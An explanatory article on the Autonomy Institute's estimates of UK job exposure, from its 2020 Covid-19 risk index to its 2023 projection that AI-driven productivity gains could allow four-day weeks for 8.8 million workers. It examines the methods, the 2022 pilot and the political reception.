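# The Autonomy Institute's research on AI, automation and job exposure in the UK

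## Autonomy and its first index of exposed jobs, up to 2020

The Autonomy Institute, usually called Autonomy, is a non-profit British think tank that studies work, climate and economic planning, and campaigns for a shorter working week with no loss of pay. Since 2020 it has also published statistics on which British jobs are exposed to outside shocks, first Covid-19 and later artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 it estimated that AI could make a four-day week possible for 8.8 million workers in Great Britain.

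These statistics measure exposure, the degree to which a technology could do a job's tasks or speed them up. The same exposure score can precede any of three outcomes. The worker may keep the job and get more done, which economists call augmentation. The employer may need fewer people, which they call displacement. Or little may change, because the software costs more than it saves.

### A think tank for shorter hours

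Will Stronge, Kyle Lewis and Julian Siravo founded Autonomy in 2017, according to the On Think Tanks directory entry *The Autonomy Institute*. Stronge, the chief executive, has a doctorate in politics and philosophy. According to Autonomy's *Our team* page, Lewis and Siravo are directors and the institute is an accredited four-day-week employer.

360Giving's *The Autonomy Institute*, a page in a database where British funders publish their grants, lists seven awards worth £122,817 between August 2020 and September 2024. The Alex Ferry Foundation made five of them (£55,250), the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust one (£34,840) and the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology one (£32,727). That comes to roughly £30,000 a year, far too little to pay Autonomy's staff, so most of its funding must come from elsewhere. It asks individual supporters for donations, takes commissions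 and sells advice. Through its Working Time Consultancy, it plans and evaluates shorter weeks for employers, and the clients who praise it there include Global Witness and a managing partner at Deloitte. Autonomy therefore has a political and a commercial interest in the four-day week, which is a good reason to look at how it arrived at its figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

The campaign took shape in February 2019, when Autonomy published *The shorter working week* (2019), a report produced with members of the 4 Day Week Campaign. John McDonnell, then Labour's shadow chancellor, called it "a vital contribution", and the New Statesman took this as the Labour leadership's endorsement. The report argued for shorter hours mostly on grounds of health, equality between the sexes, carbon emissions and the weak link between long hours and output, with automation as a further argument.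 Stronge and Harper (2019), the editors, called the new machines "both a promise and a threat". They argued that employers had mostly used earlier machines to raise output without sharing the time saved, and would keep doing so unless policy tied automation to free time.

Stronge and Harper relied on other people's estimates of the size of the threat, and did not use them very carefully. They wrote that, according to the Oxford academics Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, nearly half of UK jobs were potentially automatable. That is close to Frey and Osborne's figure for the United States; Personnel Today gives their UK estimate as 35%. Stronge and Harper also cited the accountancy firm PwC for the claim that 30% of UK jobs "will be" at high risk by the early 2030s. In *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), PwC wrote "up to 30%" and "could potentially be".

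### How an exposure index works

To produce a UK figure for job exposure, an analyst has to build an index, and nearly all such indices follow the same steps. The analyst scores each occupation on its tasks or working conditions, matches the scores to the official list of occupations, multiplies each score by the number of people in that occupation, and adds up the results for the country or for each area.

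The scores often come from O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks, skills and working conditions of each American occupation, based partly on surveys of workers. British employment figures use a different list, the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), so researchers have to match the two.

This invented example has three occupations (clerks, cooks and drivers) and two areas of 1,000 workers each. The British occupation "clerk" matches two American ones, with scores of 70 and 90, so the analyst gives it the average, 80. Cooks and drivers have one match each.

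| Invented data | Score (0–100) | Workers in Area A | Workers in Area B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 80 | 500 | 100 |
| Cooks | 30 | 300 | 300 |
| Drivers | 40 | 200 | 600 |
| Average score per worker | | 57 | 41 |
| Workers in jobs scoring 50 or more | | 500 | 100 |
| Workers in jobs scoring 35 or more | | 700 | 700 |

The average score for Area A is (500 × 80 + 300 × 30 + 200 × 40) ÷ 1,000 = 57. With a cut-off of 50, Area A has five times as many exposed workers as Area B. If the analyst lowers the cut-off to 35, the two areas have the same number, though the jobs are unchanged. Clerks get the same score in both areas, even if their tasks differ, so every difference between the areas comes from their mix of occupations.

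Matching British occupations to American ones is less exact than it looks. Day, Dickerson and colleagues (2023), in _Mapping UK SOC2020 to O*NET_, matched the 412 groups of the current British list to 1,016 American occupations. Their software compared about 30,000 British job titles with 55,000 American ones, and a human expert made the final choice. Only 168 British groups (41%) had a single match. The average was 2.81, and one group had 38. For 64 groups the first search found nothing suitable, so the team searched again, starting from the American occupations. Another 22 matched only American occupations without any data, so the expert picked the next closest. This kind of judgement is probably unavoidable, but readers can't see it in a score out of 100.

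Even when the titles match well, the British job may differ from the American one. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), which used the same American working-conditions data during the pandemic, conceded that practices "may be slightly different in the US" (ONS, 2020).

### The Jobs at Risk Index

Autonomy published its first index on 24 March 2020, the day after the first lockdown began. *The Jobs at Risk Index (JARI)* (Kikuchi and Khurana, 2020) scored 273 British occupations for the risk of catching Covid-19 at work. It adapted a New York Times analysis of American jobs and added British data on employment, pay and sex. The index was the start of the Autonomy Data Unit, the institute's statistics and software team, whose *Field Manual* (2026) lists it as "the origin project". Lukas Kikuchi, who trained in statistical physics, directs the unit. Autonomy says the unit works with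 "progressive actors" such as local authorities, unions and political parties.

The index uses two O*NET questions. One measures how close workers are to other people, from 0 (nobody within 100 feet) through 75 (arm's length) to 100 (near touching). The other measures how often the job exposes them to disease or infection, from 0 (never) to 100 (every day). Kikuchi and Khurana mistakenly swapped the labels for 25 and 50 on the disease scale. In the ONS's version, 25 means at least once a year and 50 means at least once a month. The error appears to affect only the caption, since the scores came directly from the database.

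They then treated the two scores as the sides of a right-angled triangle. With E for exposure to disease and P for proximity, their Risk Indication Factor is the length of the long side, as a percentage of the greatest length possible:

Risk = 100 × √(E² + P²) ÷ √(100² + 100²) = √((E² + P²) ÷ 2)

Nurses score 95 for disease and 94 for proximity, which gives an overall score of 95. Care workers score 63 and 84, which gives 74. The published figures are consistent with the formula, which gives more weight to the higher of the two scores. Sales assistants, with 19 for disease and 69 for proximity, score 51 overall, while a simple average would give 44. The formula therefore puts them above the threshold of 50 that Kikuchi and Khurana set for jobs "At Risk".

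They set two more thresholds, at 60 for "Significant Risk" and at 70 for "High Risk". Between 10 and 11 million people worked in occupations above the first threshold (the page gives both numbers), more than 5 million in occupations above 60, and 3,243,400 in the 28 occupations above 70. A job with no exposure to disease would need a proximity score of 99 to reach 70, so hairdressers and bar staff had little chance of making the high-risk list. It consists mostly of health and care jobs, but also includes prison officers, nursery nurses, undertakers, caretakers, vets and veterinary nurses. The American survey asked about disease in general, in normal times, not about the coronavirus.

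Kikuchi and Khurana counted workers in 22 of the 28 occupations as key workers, who had to keep going in to work during lockdown. Women held about 2.5 million of the high-risk jobs, or 77%. Full-time pay in these jobs averaged £574 a week, or £552 without doctors, against a national median of £585. The gap is small, but across all the occupations they found that lower pay was associated with higher risk.

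The most quoted result was that 1,060,400 people in high-risk jobs earned "poverty wages", and that 98% of them were women. Kikuchi and Khurana set the line at two-thirds of median full-time pay, or £390 a week. They counted every woman in the high-risk occupations where the median woman earned less than that, and every man in those where the median man did. Among care workers, the median woman earned £384 and the median man £408, so the total included all female care workers, even those who earned more than £390, and no male care workers, however little they earned. The 98% therefore doesn't measure the share of women among badly paid people in high-risk jobs. That share was surely high, but it can't be calculated from these data.

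### Reception

The figures spread quickly. Autonomy's own Data Unit manual mentions their use on *Peston*, the ITV political programme. In Women's Budget Group's *Low paid women at highest risk of exposure to Covid 19* (2020), published six days after the index, the group's director Mary-Ann Stephenson called the numbers "still a shock" and demanded sick pay that people could live on. Shaw (2020), writing for the union United Voices of the World, expected the figures to be "crucial ammunition" for trade unions, and pointed out that they left out ethnic minority and migrant workers.

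The low-pay figure changed most as others repeated it. HRreview misreported it as women holding 98% of lower-paid jobs in general. Early's *Women fighting Covid-19 on poverty pay* listed pharmacists among the badly paid, but they earned £804 a week, and Autonomy had meant pharmacy assistants. The Women's Budget Group's later briefing, *Crises Collide* (2020), lowered the low-pay threshold from two-thirds of median pay to 60%. That would be £351 a week, which would exclude the female care workers, who make up much of the million.

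In May the ONS published its own version, which the BBC made into a look-up tool for readers. In the ONS version, women held 75% of the jobs with the highest exposure, close to Autonomy's 77%. Both used the same American scores, so the agreement shows that Autonomy handled the data competently, but it can't show that the scores predicted who would fall ill.

Death records are a better test of that, and the index matches them only moderately well. The ONS's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) related deaths by occupation, England and Wales* (2020) covers people aged 20 to 64 whose deaths were registered between 9 March and 25 May. Male care workers died at a rate of 71.1 per 100,000, against 19.1 for all men of that age, which fits the index. But the rate was 74.0 for male security guards, 65.3 for taxi drivers and 56.8 for chefs, and none of these jobs is on Autonomy's high-risk list. Women in health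 care had a rate of 11.0, not significantly different from the 9.7 for all women. The ONS adjusted for age but not for ethnicity or place of residence, and warned that the rates don't prove that the job caused the deaths. Protective equipment and the lockdown had also changed how exposed workers were in practice.

### From infection to automation

The Jobs at Risk Index measured exposure to infection, not automation, though its name could now suggest the latter. An occupation can rank high on one risk and low on the other. Doctors are on Autonomy's high-risk list for Covid, but ONS (2019), in a study of automation, put them among the three occupations least at risk. (Waiters, shelf fillers and elementary sales workers were most at risk.) The economists Chernoff and Warman (2020), in *COVID-19 and Implications for Automation*, assessed the two risks separately for American jobs. They looked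 for occupations with both a high infection risk and a high potential for automation, on the theory that employers might replace workers who could fall ill.

To study AI, Autonomy could reuse the index's matching of American and British occupations, its weighting by employment, and its link to pay and sex. It would need a new way to score what a job consists of, because the two survey questions, the triangle formula and the cut-offs at 50, 60 and 70 would not carry over.

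Autonomy's first attempt at an index of exposed jobs relied on existing ONS estimates of automation risk, apparently those of 2019. In *A Future Fit For Wales*, a report for the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, Calvert Jump, Frayne and colleagues (2022) combined these estimates with Welsh employment data. They marked six of the nine broad occupational categories as high-risk, meaning that the ONS classed at least half of the jobs in each as "at risk", and took this as "indicative of potential disruption".

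That label must cover more than the ONS's own high-risk band. Of the 19.9 million jobs in the 2019 study, 1.5 million were at high risk, 12.9 million at moderate risk and 5.5 million at low risk, according to OT's *1.5m UK workers in jobs at high risk of automation* (2019). With under 8% of jobs at high risk, six of nine categories could hardly reach one half unless the label also covered moderate-risk jobs. Calvert Jump and colleagues were more cautious about what employers would do. They noted that cheap labour gives British firms little reason to invest in labour-saving machines, so jobs that are easy to automate might not be automated.

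## The 2023 estimates of who could work a four-day week

For its Welsh report, Autonomy had borrowed the ONS's estimates of automation risk. It published its own calculation for AI on 20 November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *GPT-4 (Day Week): Great Britain Edition* (Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge, 2023) estimated how many people could work shorter hours for the same pay by 2033 if employers used large language models (LLMs) for that purpose. LLMs are AI systems that are trained on text and can write, summarise, answer questions and produce computer code. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model at the time. According to DailyAI, one of the paper's funders was the Barry Amiel and Norman Melburn Trust, which promotes the study of Marxism and the history of socialism.

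The report has two scenarios. In the first, 8.8 million workers, or 28% of the workforce in Great Britain, have a four-day week of 32 hours instead of 40. In the second, 27.9 million workers, or 88%, including those 8.8 million, work at least 10% fewer hours.

Both percentages imply a workforce of 31 to 32 million, which is nearly everyone in work, including part-timers. Someone who works 20 hours a week can't drop to 32, so for part-timers the first scenario presumably means working a fifth less than they do now. More than 2.7 million UK workers reported having a four-day week in 2025, according to the World Economic Forum (2025), so the 8.8 million people whose jobs could support one by 2033 may include some who already have it.

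### From exposure scores to hours

To the scores and employment figures of an ordinary exposure index, the calculation adds a forecast of how much AI will raise productivity.

The scores probably come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Autonomy's post announcing the report, reprinted by DailyAI, credited "IMF and Goldman Sachs data". That same year the IMF published *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023), whose exposure index builds on scores that Felten, Raj and Seamans calculated for American occupations in 2021. *Millions could be working a four-day week by 2033 thanks to AI* (Hurst, 2023) adds that Autonomy used O*NET, the American database behind its Covid index. *Will AI lead to a four-day workweek, reduce office hours?* (Firstpost, 2023) repeats The Independent's list of the occupations most likely to gain, where the American origin shows in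 entries such as "search marketing strategists" and primary school teachers "except special education".

The forecast comes from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5% a year. Over ten years that compounds to 1.015¹⁰ = 1.16, so the average worker would produce about 16% more per hour in 2033.

In Autonomy's results, 12% of workers miss the 10% threshold and 28% pass the 20% threshold. A uniform gain of 16% would put every worker between the two, so Garcia and colleagues must have given more exposed occupations larger gains. Their summary doesn't include the formula, but the simplest one would make each occupation's gain proportional to its exposure score. The invented clerks, cooks and drivers from the explanation of exposure indices can illustrate this. The average score across the two invented areas is 49, so a score of 49 corresponds to a gain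 of 16%.

| Invented data | Score | Gain after ten years | Passes 10% | Passes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 80 | 26% | yes | yes |
| Drivers | 40 | 13% | yes | no |
| Cooks | 30 | 9.8% | no | no |

Half the workers in Area A are clerks, so half could have a four-day week. In Area B, a tenth of workers could. But 70% of the workers in both areas could have a 10% shorter week.

Autonomy's published shares are consistent with a rule of this kind. If the gains averaged 23% in the top group, 15% in the middle group and 7% among the workers who miss both thresholds, the overall average would be about 16%. Other rules could also produce the same shares. The choice of rule matters because one that spread the gain more evenly would leave fewer people above 20%, even with the same forecast and exposure scores.

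### Where the four-day weeks would be

In London, 33% of workers (1.5 million people) could have a four-day week. Autonomy's totals imply a share of about 27% for the rest of Great Britain. The gap is smaller for a 10% cut in working hours, which 89% of workers in London and 88% nationally could have.

The differences between individual councils are larger. Garcia and colleagues list the City of London, Wokingham, Elmbridge, Wandsworth, St Albans and Westminster among the top areas. The Independent's *The eight UK areas where workers are most likely to move* adds Kensington and Chelsea and Richmond upon Thames. According to Computer Weekly's *AI productivity gains could result in four-day weeks for millions*, at least a third of the workforce could have a four-day week in 44 local authorities in England and Wales, 18 of them in London. These figures are for council areas and can't be applied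 to parliamentary constituencies.

Rich areas lead because LLMs work with text, as well-paid office workers do. The listed occupations include lawyers, financial managers, accountants, management analysts and human resources specialists. Pizzinelli and colleagues also found that high earners were more likely to be in highly exposed occupations. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, an economics group at the University of Pennsylvania, puts peak exposure at around the 80th percentile of American earnings, where AI could automate about half of the work. The lowest-paid occupations are the least exposed. In Autonomy's Covid index, by contrast, higher risks went with lower pay.

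Elmbridge, Wokingham and St Albans are commuter districts, which suggests that Autonomy counted people by where they live rather than where they work. If so, the map shows where people would spend their extra free time, but many of the employers who would have to grant people in Elmbridge a shorter week are in London.

Autonomy published a US edition on the same day. In it, Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge (2023) estimated that 35 million American workers (28%) could have a four-day week and 128 million (71%) a week at least 10% shorter. At least one of these four figures is wrong, because the first pair implies a workforce of 125 million and the second one of 180 million. The corresponding estimates in *GPT-4 (Day Week): Canada Edition* (Garcia, Kikuchi and Stronge, 2024) are consistent with each other, at 5.6 million (25%) and 20 million (91%).

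### The arithmetic

Output is hours worked multiplied by output per hour. If hours fall by a share h and productivity rises by a share g, output stays the same only when

(1 − h) × (1 + g) = 1, which gives g = h ÷ (1 − h)

A cut in hours always requires a larger percentage gain in productivity to keep output the same, because the gain applies to fewer hours.

| Week, down from 40 hours | Cut in hours | Gain needed | Growth needed each year for ten years |
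|---|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | 10% | 11.1% | 1.06% |
| 34.5 hours | 13.8% | 16% | 1.5% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 25% | 2.26% |

Garcia and colleagues use lower thresholds. They match a 10% cut in hours with a 10% gain in productivity, and for London they attribute the 20% cut to "AI-led productivity gains of 20%". The first pairing barely reduces output, to 0.9 × 1.1 = 99% of its old level, but the second reduces it to 0.8 × 1.2 = 96%. In the second case, with pay unchanged, the employer would pay about 4% more for each unit of output.

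The pairing is exact if a "gain of 20%" means that AI saves a fifth of the time a job takes, because the worker can then do the same work in a fifth fewer hours. But the Goldman Sachs forecast then needs converting too, because it is about output, and a 16% rise in output per hour saves only 13.8% of the time.

The missing 4% could come from the shorter week itself, though Garcia and colleagues don't say so directly. They expected "extra productivity-enhancing side effects" on top of the gains from AI, because rested staff fall ill less often and stay longer in their jobs. They pointed to the British trial of 2022, which Autonomy helped to run. Of the 61 companies in the trial, 56 kept the four-day week afterwards, and revenue stayed largely the same. On that evidence, an extra 4% or so seems quite possible, at least in firms like those that volunteered.

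The companies in the trial, however, shortened the week without waiting for AI. The climate company Earthly had worked four days for more than a year before it adopted ChatGPT, its chief executive told Prakash (2023) in *AI should make the 4-day work week possible for millions of workers*. If better organisation alone can make up for the lost day in many offices, a threshold for AI gains identifies only the workers for whom AI could do so, not everyone who could work a four-day week.

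A strict threshold of 25% would lower the figure of 8.8 million by the number of workers with gains between 20% and 25%, which the published totals don't show. The 27.9 million would probably change less, since the threshold would rise only from 10% to 11.1%.

If the average gain of 16% were shared equally, everyone would work about 34.5 hours a week, too many for a four-day week. Autonomy's estimate of 8.8 million assumes that workers in each occupation keep their own gain. Stronge called for "four-day working weeks for all" when he presented the report, but on this assumption only the more exposed 28% would get them. Extending them to cleaners and cooks would require moving part of the gain from occupations such as law, through taxes, prices or public spending.

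### The forecast behind the figures

Every number in the report depends on Goldman Sachs's 1.5% a year, and other economists expect far less. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate for the United States is 1.5% in total by 2035. That would allow a 40-hour week to be cut by 35 minutes, compared with five and a half hours under Autonomy's assumption. Daron Acemoglu's estimate, which the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) reviews, is under 0.66% over ten years, though this covers the productivity of labour and capital combined. If the average gain were as small as either estimate, an occupation would need more than ten times the average to reach 20%, and almost none would.

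These low estimates may be wrong too. Acemoglu's method limits the total gain according to the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do, and that share has grown since. The 8.8 million figure is best read as the result of one optimistic forecast. Autonomy would have helped readers by publishing the same calculation for gains of, say, 0.5% and 1% a year.

The figures also depend on nearly every employer adopting the technology and using it well. Garcia and colleagues acknowledged that adoption is always uneven and varies with wages, government policy, monopoly power and union membership, and wrote that their paper "identifies an opportunity and not a destiny". Stronge told Prakash that such studies begin to show "what a full optimization of the tech would do", which describes an upper limit. He expected the full benefit only when LLMs had become as common as email, and added that "we're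 not quite there yet".

If Autonomy did use the IMF's index, the underlying exposure scores are older than ChatGPT. Scores from 2023 are also dated. Cohere (2026), an AI company, points out that the most widely cited set measures what was technically feasible for a model of GPT-4's generation. Models have improved greatly since then, so the scores probably understate how much of a job AI can now help with. Autonomy takes the total gain from Goldman Sachs and uses the scores to divide it up, so newer scores would mainly change which occupations and areas gain most. They wouldn't necessarily raise the 8.8 million, and a larger total gain would need a new forecast.

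### Shorter weeks or fewer workers

A high exposure score is also weak evidence that the time saved can become a day off. Primary school teachers are on the list of likely winners. An LLM can help them plan lessons and write reports, but somebody still has to teach the children on Friday. Receptionists and customer service staff, also on the list, have to cover opening hours. For jobs like these, a four-day week needs a new rota and often extra staff, even if AI saves a fifth of the work. It is easier to justify for an accountant who can finish the same accounts by Thursday.

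Even where AI saves enough time for a day off, employers can use the saving to cut staff instead. Suppose five people in an office each work 40 hours a week, and AI makes them all 25% more productive. The employer can give everyone a 32-hour week, or keep four people on 40 hours and dismiss the fifth. Both options provide 160 hours of work and the same output as before, but the employer pays five salaries in the first and four in the second. If the 8.8 million all worked full time, the hours they gave up would equal the work of about 1.8 million full-time employees, though this is not a forecast of job losses.

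This is why Garcia and colleagues could treat high exposure as good news. They assumed that AI would save time, asked who should have that time, and argued that shorter weeks offered "the possibility of avoiding mass unemployment". Stronge complained that too many studies looked only at profits or at "a jobs apocalypse". The proposal is coherent, but the calculation can't show that employers would choose shorter weeks.

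The historical record is mixed. Carl Frey, the Oxford academic whose estimates of automation Autonomy had cited in 2019, told Prakash that American working weeks had fallen from more than 70 hours in some industries to 40. People could have taken all the gains of the 20th century as leisure, he said, but took much of them as income. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argued that the gains from new technology tend to go to companies, and that the personal computer, for example, extended work into evenings and weekends. Garcia and colleagues agreed that employers and workers don't always share the gains evenly, and that access to collective bargaining affects the split.

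They also knew that some exposed workers might lose out. ITPro's *Generative AI could be the key to delivering a four-day working week* quotes their summary of the IMF's research, which mentions a "risk of displacement or reduced hours" for workers in rich countries. In the IMF research, Pizzinelli and colleagues separated the likely winners from the likely losers by scoring each occupation for complementarity as well as exposure. Complementarity is how far an occupation's social setting, ethical demands, physical conditions and skills protect it from replacement. IMF slides give judges and clerical workers as examples. Both are highly exposed, but law and custom require a human judge, so AI is more likely to help judges and to replace clerks.

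Autonomy's list of likely winners includes lawyers and financial managers as well as office clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that high earners tend to combine high exposure with high complementarity, so lawyers probably have more protection against job losses than clerks, as well as more bargaining power. The productivity gains that could make a four-day week possible for clerks could equally lead employers to cut some of their jobs.

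## Sharing the gains: proposals, press and politics since 2023

Employers could use the time AI saves to cut staff instead of hours, so Autonomy added policy proposals to its estimates. Garcia and colleagues wanted public and private employers to adopt AI early and use the time saved to shorten the working week at full pay.

### What Autonomy asked for

Autonomy did not expect AI to lead to shorter working hours unprompted. According to Computer Weekly, which gave the fullest press account of the proposals, it called for "automation hubs" that would help employers adopt LLMs and shorten working hours as part of the same deal. The hubs would be based on agreements between unions and industry. Each sector could have its own branch, perhaps in each local authority, with experts on both the work and the software. The hubs would also try to bring AI into sectors that invest little.

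Garcia and colleagues also wanted an industrial strategy with incentives and regulations for private firms, and a say for the workers who would use the new tools. It would cover "national, federal and municipal levels". Britain has no federal level, so the passage was probably written with the US edition in mind. The hubs would encourage adoption through "whichever financial and incentives are made available", which leaves the cost unspecified. Their effect would depend largely on whether employers could accept the help without changing working hours.

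The proposals rest on the economic argument that a fall in the amount of work needn't put anyone out of a job. The American economist Alex Tabarrok made the same point to Lichtenberg (2026), in *You’re looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, saying that less work could mean unemployment, but also a shorter week, a longer retirement or more holidays. The headline equates 40% unemployment with a three-day week. Total hours fall by 40% in both cases, but everyone still has a job with a three-day week, whereas 40% unemployment leaves two-fifths of workers without wages.

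Even if AI raises output per hour by the 25% that a 32-hour week at full pay requires, workers receive the whole gain as free time, leaving none of it for profits, lower prices or the AI subscription. A competitor that used the same software to cut staff instead could charge less.

That is a good reason for the industry-wide agreements Autonomy proposed. But fewer than a quarter of UK employees belong to a union, and the share is even lower in private firms. In most private workplaces, nobody could negotiate such an agreement.

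### The 2022 pilot

Autonomy's main evidence that employers can afford a shorter week is the British pilot of 2022, which it organised with two campaign groups, the 4 Day Week Campaign and 4 Day Week Global. From June to December, 61 organisations with about 2,900 staff took part. *The Results Are In* (Lewis, Stronge and colleagues, 2023) reports that employers had two months of workshops and mentoring beforehand and could choose their own model, as long as they kept pay at 100% and gave staff a "meaningful" cut in hours. Some closed on Fridays. At a digital marketing agency that had to stay open all week, colleagues with similar skills paired up and took different days off. A restaurant averaged 32 working hours a week over the year, with longer opening times in summer.

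The average working week fell by only four hours, from 38 to 34, because some employers cut fewer than eight hours and some staff still worked on their day off. This cut of about 10% is half the size of the one in Autonomy's four-day-week scenario for AI. If output stayed the same, output per hour rose by about 12%. A firm that achieved this gain by reorganising its work would need AI to raise output per hour by roughly another 12% to go from 40 hours to 32 without losing output.

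Whether output did stay the same is uncertain, because the organisations kept such different records that the researchers collected no common measure of productivity. Revenue, which they used instead, rose by 1.4% over the trial in the 23 organisations that supplied enough data. In a separate group of 24, it was 35% higher than in a comparable earlier period, usually the same months of 2021. Each figure therefore leaves out most of the 61 organisations. Lewis and colleagues mention no adjustment for inflation, which was around 10% in Britain at the time, so the 1.4% rise may well have been a small fall in real terms. The 35% rise probably owes more to the recovery from the pandemic, and to fast-growing firms, than to the shorter working week.

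The results for staff are more convincing. About 1,400 people, just under half the staff, completed surveys both before and after the trial, and 71% reported less burnout and 39% less stress. The Boston College researchers emailed the surveys directly to employees and kept individual answers from employers, which made honest answers more likely. But the employees knew that good results would help them keep their day off.

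Resignations fell from 2 to 0.8 per 100 employees. In the body of the report, Lewis and colleagues say they can't call this fall, or the falls in absence and hiring, statistically significant, but in their summary they wrote that the number of staff leaving had "decreased significantly", by 57%.

The pilot had no control group and compared each organisation only with its own past. Every employer had volunteered. Of the 70 that signed up, nine dropped out before the start, most often because they felt unprepared. Two-thirds of the participating organisations had 25 or fewer staff. Marketing agencies and professional services were the largest groups, and 68% of the surveyed employees had a degree. The results are good evidence about small, willing, office-based employers but much weaker evidence about supermarkets or hospitals.

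*Making It Stick* (Pignon, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) found that one year later, at least 54 of the 61 organisations still had the policy and at least 31 had made it permanent. Five had stopped and two didn't reply. (The introduction puts the share that kept the policy at 96%, which fits only the 28 organisations in the follow-up study. For all 61 it was 89%.) These figures are probably the best evidence from the pilot, since the employers had seen the costs for more than a year. A small consultancy that dropped the policy had trouble with differing staff preferences, half-hearted senior managers and an industry that still worked longer hours.

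The pilot ended within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so it can't show what employers do with time that AI saves. Seminal's *Could a four-day week work for everyone?* describes a new, larger European project on shorter weeks, led by the University of Salford, with data on around 390 firms and 12,000 workers. The researchers also plan to study experiments that failed.

### From "could" to "likely"

Autonomy's AI estimates came with a major condition, which some journalists reported. Computer Weekly wrote that hours could fall "if LLMs are deployed in the right way", and that this would take political action. The headline of Prakash's *Fortune* article was firmer: AI "should make the 4-day work week possible for millions of workers".

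Autonomy had estimated how many people could work a four-day week if their employers agreed. HR Grapevine's *AI to make a third of UK workforce switch to 4-day week* left out that condition and described AI as "likely to make nearly a third of the UK workforce switch" within ten years. The headline also omitted "likely" and rounded 28% up to a third. The article gave the current week as 44 hours instead of 40, and the target year as 2023 instead of 2033.

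Other journalists misunderstood how the two scenarios fit together. Hurst reported for Euronews that "a further 27.9 million" workers could have their hours cut by at least 10%, but that figure already includes the 8.8 million who could have a four-day week. Adding them would give 36.7 million, more than the entire workforce. Prakash wrote that 8.8 million people could have a 32-hour week in either scenario, though the second requires only a 10% cut.

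### Campaigners, unions and MPs

Phil Lindsey of the 4 Day Week Campaign used the number in an article for Tribune, a socialist magazine, writing that "up to 9 million workers" could have a four-day week in less than a decade through AI alone. Lindsey was more careful than HR Grapevine, calling "could" the "operative word" because nothing obliged employers to share the benefits. The article urged unions to include a 32-hour week in their pay claims. If an employer refused a 5% rise, for instance, a union could ask for a four-day-week trial as part of the deal.

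MPs who support a shorter week have relied on Autonomy's other research. In February 2025 Peter Dowd, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Employment Rights Bill that would set up a Working Time Council to advise on a move to a four-day week. Moss (2025), in *MPs table amendment for new four-day week body*, quotes Dowd as saying that the productivity benefits of AI "must be passed back to workers in more free leisure time". In the Commons debate a month later, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament as *Debate between Peter Dowd and Alison Griffiths* (2025), he listed AI among the changes that would eventually lead to a four-day week. His evidence came from the 2022 pilot. In *Four Day Working Week*, his own version of the speech, Dowd credits Autonomy and repeats the 35% rise in revenue and the claim that departures had "decreased significantly".

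Sixteen MPs signed a motion, published by UK Parliament (2024), that calls for a large public-sector pilot. They included John McDonnell, the former shadow chancellor who had praised Autonomy's 2019 report. The motion cites a report by Autonomy and the organisation Alda on Iceland, where the economy outperformed most of Europe after a move to shorter hours. Bell Ribeiro-Addy, one of the motion's sponsors, also cited the Iceland report in the Commons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions*.

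The public-service union UNISON wants workers to share the gains from AI through shorter hours, and cites the 2022 trials as evidence. UNISON's *Seize the day and keep the pay* points out that the union's members work many different shift patterns, so some would prefer shorter days to a day off. None of these statements by MPs and unions cites the 2023 AI figures. A completed trial is probably easier to defend in Parliament than a ten-year projection.

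Unions have also begun to bargain over a four-day week. In October 2026 the Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS), which represents civil servants, was preparing a ballot on one, along with pay and working conditions, according to International Business Times UK's *UK Public and Commercial Services Union Demands Raise, Shorter Work Week* (2026).

### The government's position

The government does not support a general move to a four-day week. In February 2025 Baroness Jones, a business minister, told the House of Lords that the government had made "no specific assessment of the four-day week" and had no plans to mandate one. In her answer, printed in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of St Albans asks about 4-day week productivity* (2025), she pointed instead to better access to flexible working.

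The government's tone towards councils has hardened. South Cambridgeshire District Council ran the first four-day-week trial in British local government, and Lindsey credits the trial with saving more than £550,000 by filling hard-to-fill posts. The Conservative government twice sent the council formal notices requiring it to show it was giving value for money. Local Government Lawyer's *Ministry rules out reissuing best value notice to council* reports that in November 2024 the new Labour government declined to issue another and promised to stop "micromanaging local authorities".

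Thirteen months later, Steve Reed, the local government secretary, warned councils against "full-time pay for part-time work". He wrote that the practice "without compelling justification" would count as one sign that a council might be failing, according to The Independent. Alison McGovern, a minister in the same department, confirmed in March 2026 that the guidance was still in force (Parallel Parliament, *Local Government*, 2026). Autonomy had wanted public employers to be among the first to shorten the week. A council might argue that it had a compelling justification if AI helped its staff do five days' work in four, but the phrase "part-time work" suggests that ministers would judge it by hours worked.

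The government talks about training when it discusses AI and jobs. In August 2026 the Labour MP Afzal Khan asked what it was doing about the risk that AI would displace workers. The minister Andrew Western's reply, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), lists a new AI Economics Institute, free courses intended to reach 10 million workers by 2030, and training and job placements for young people, but doesn't mention working hours.

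### Who gets the time?

The main objection to Autonomy's plan is that employers will keep the gains. Schawbel (2026), who supports shorter weeks and considers the evidence for their benefits strong, makes this objection in *AI will not give you Fridays off*. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week, but Americans still average 34 hours, down from 38 in 1950, despite the computer and the internet. Schawbel quotes Mark Dixon, chief executive of the office provider IWG, who argues that firms with rising costs can't pay the same wages for fewer hours, and that AI will create more work.

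Dan McQuillan, a lecturer in creative and social computing, warned in 2023 that businesses would be tempted to restore short-term profits by "substituting workers with large language models". Computer Weekly quotes the warning from McQuillan's written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. Shorter weeks would be needed to prevent unemployment only if McQuillan is right and some people lose their jobs, because on Dixon's view people keep both their jobs and their long hours.

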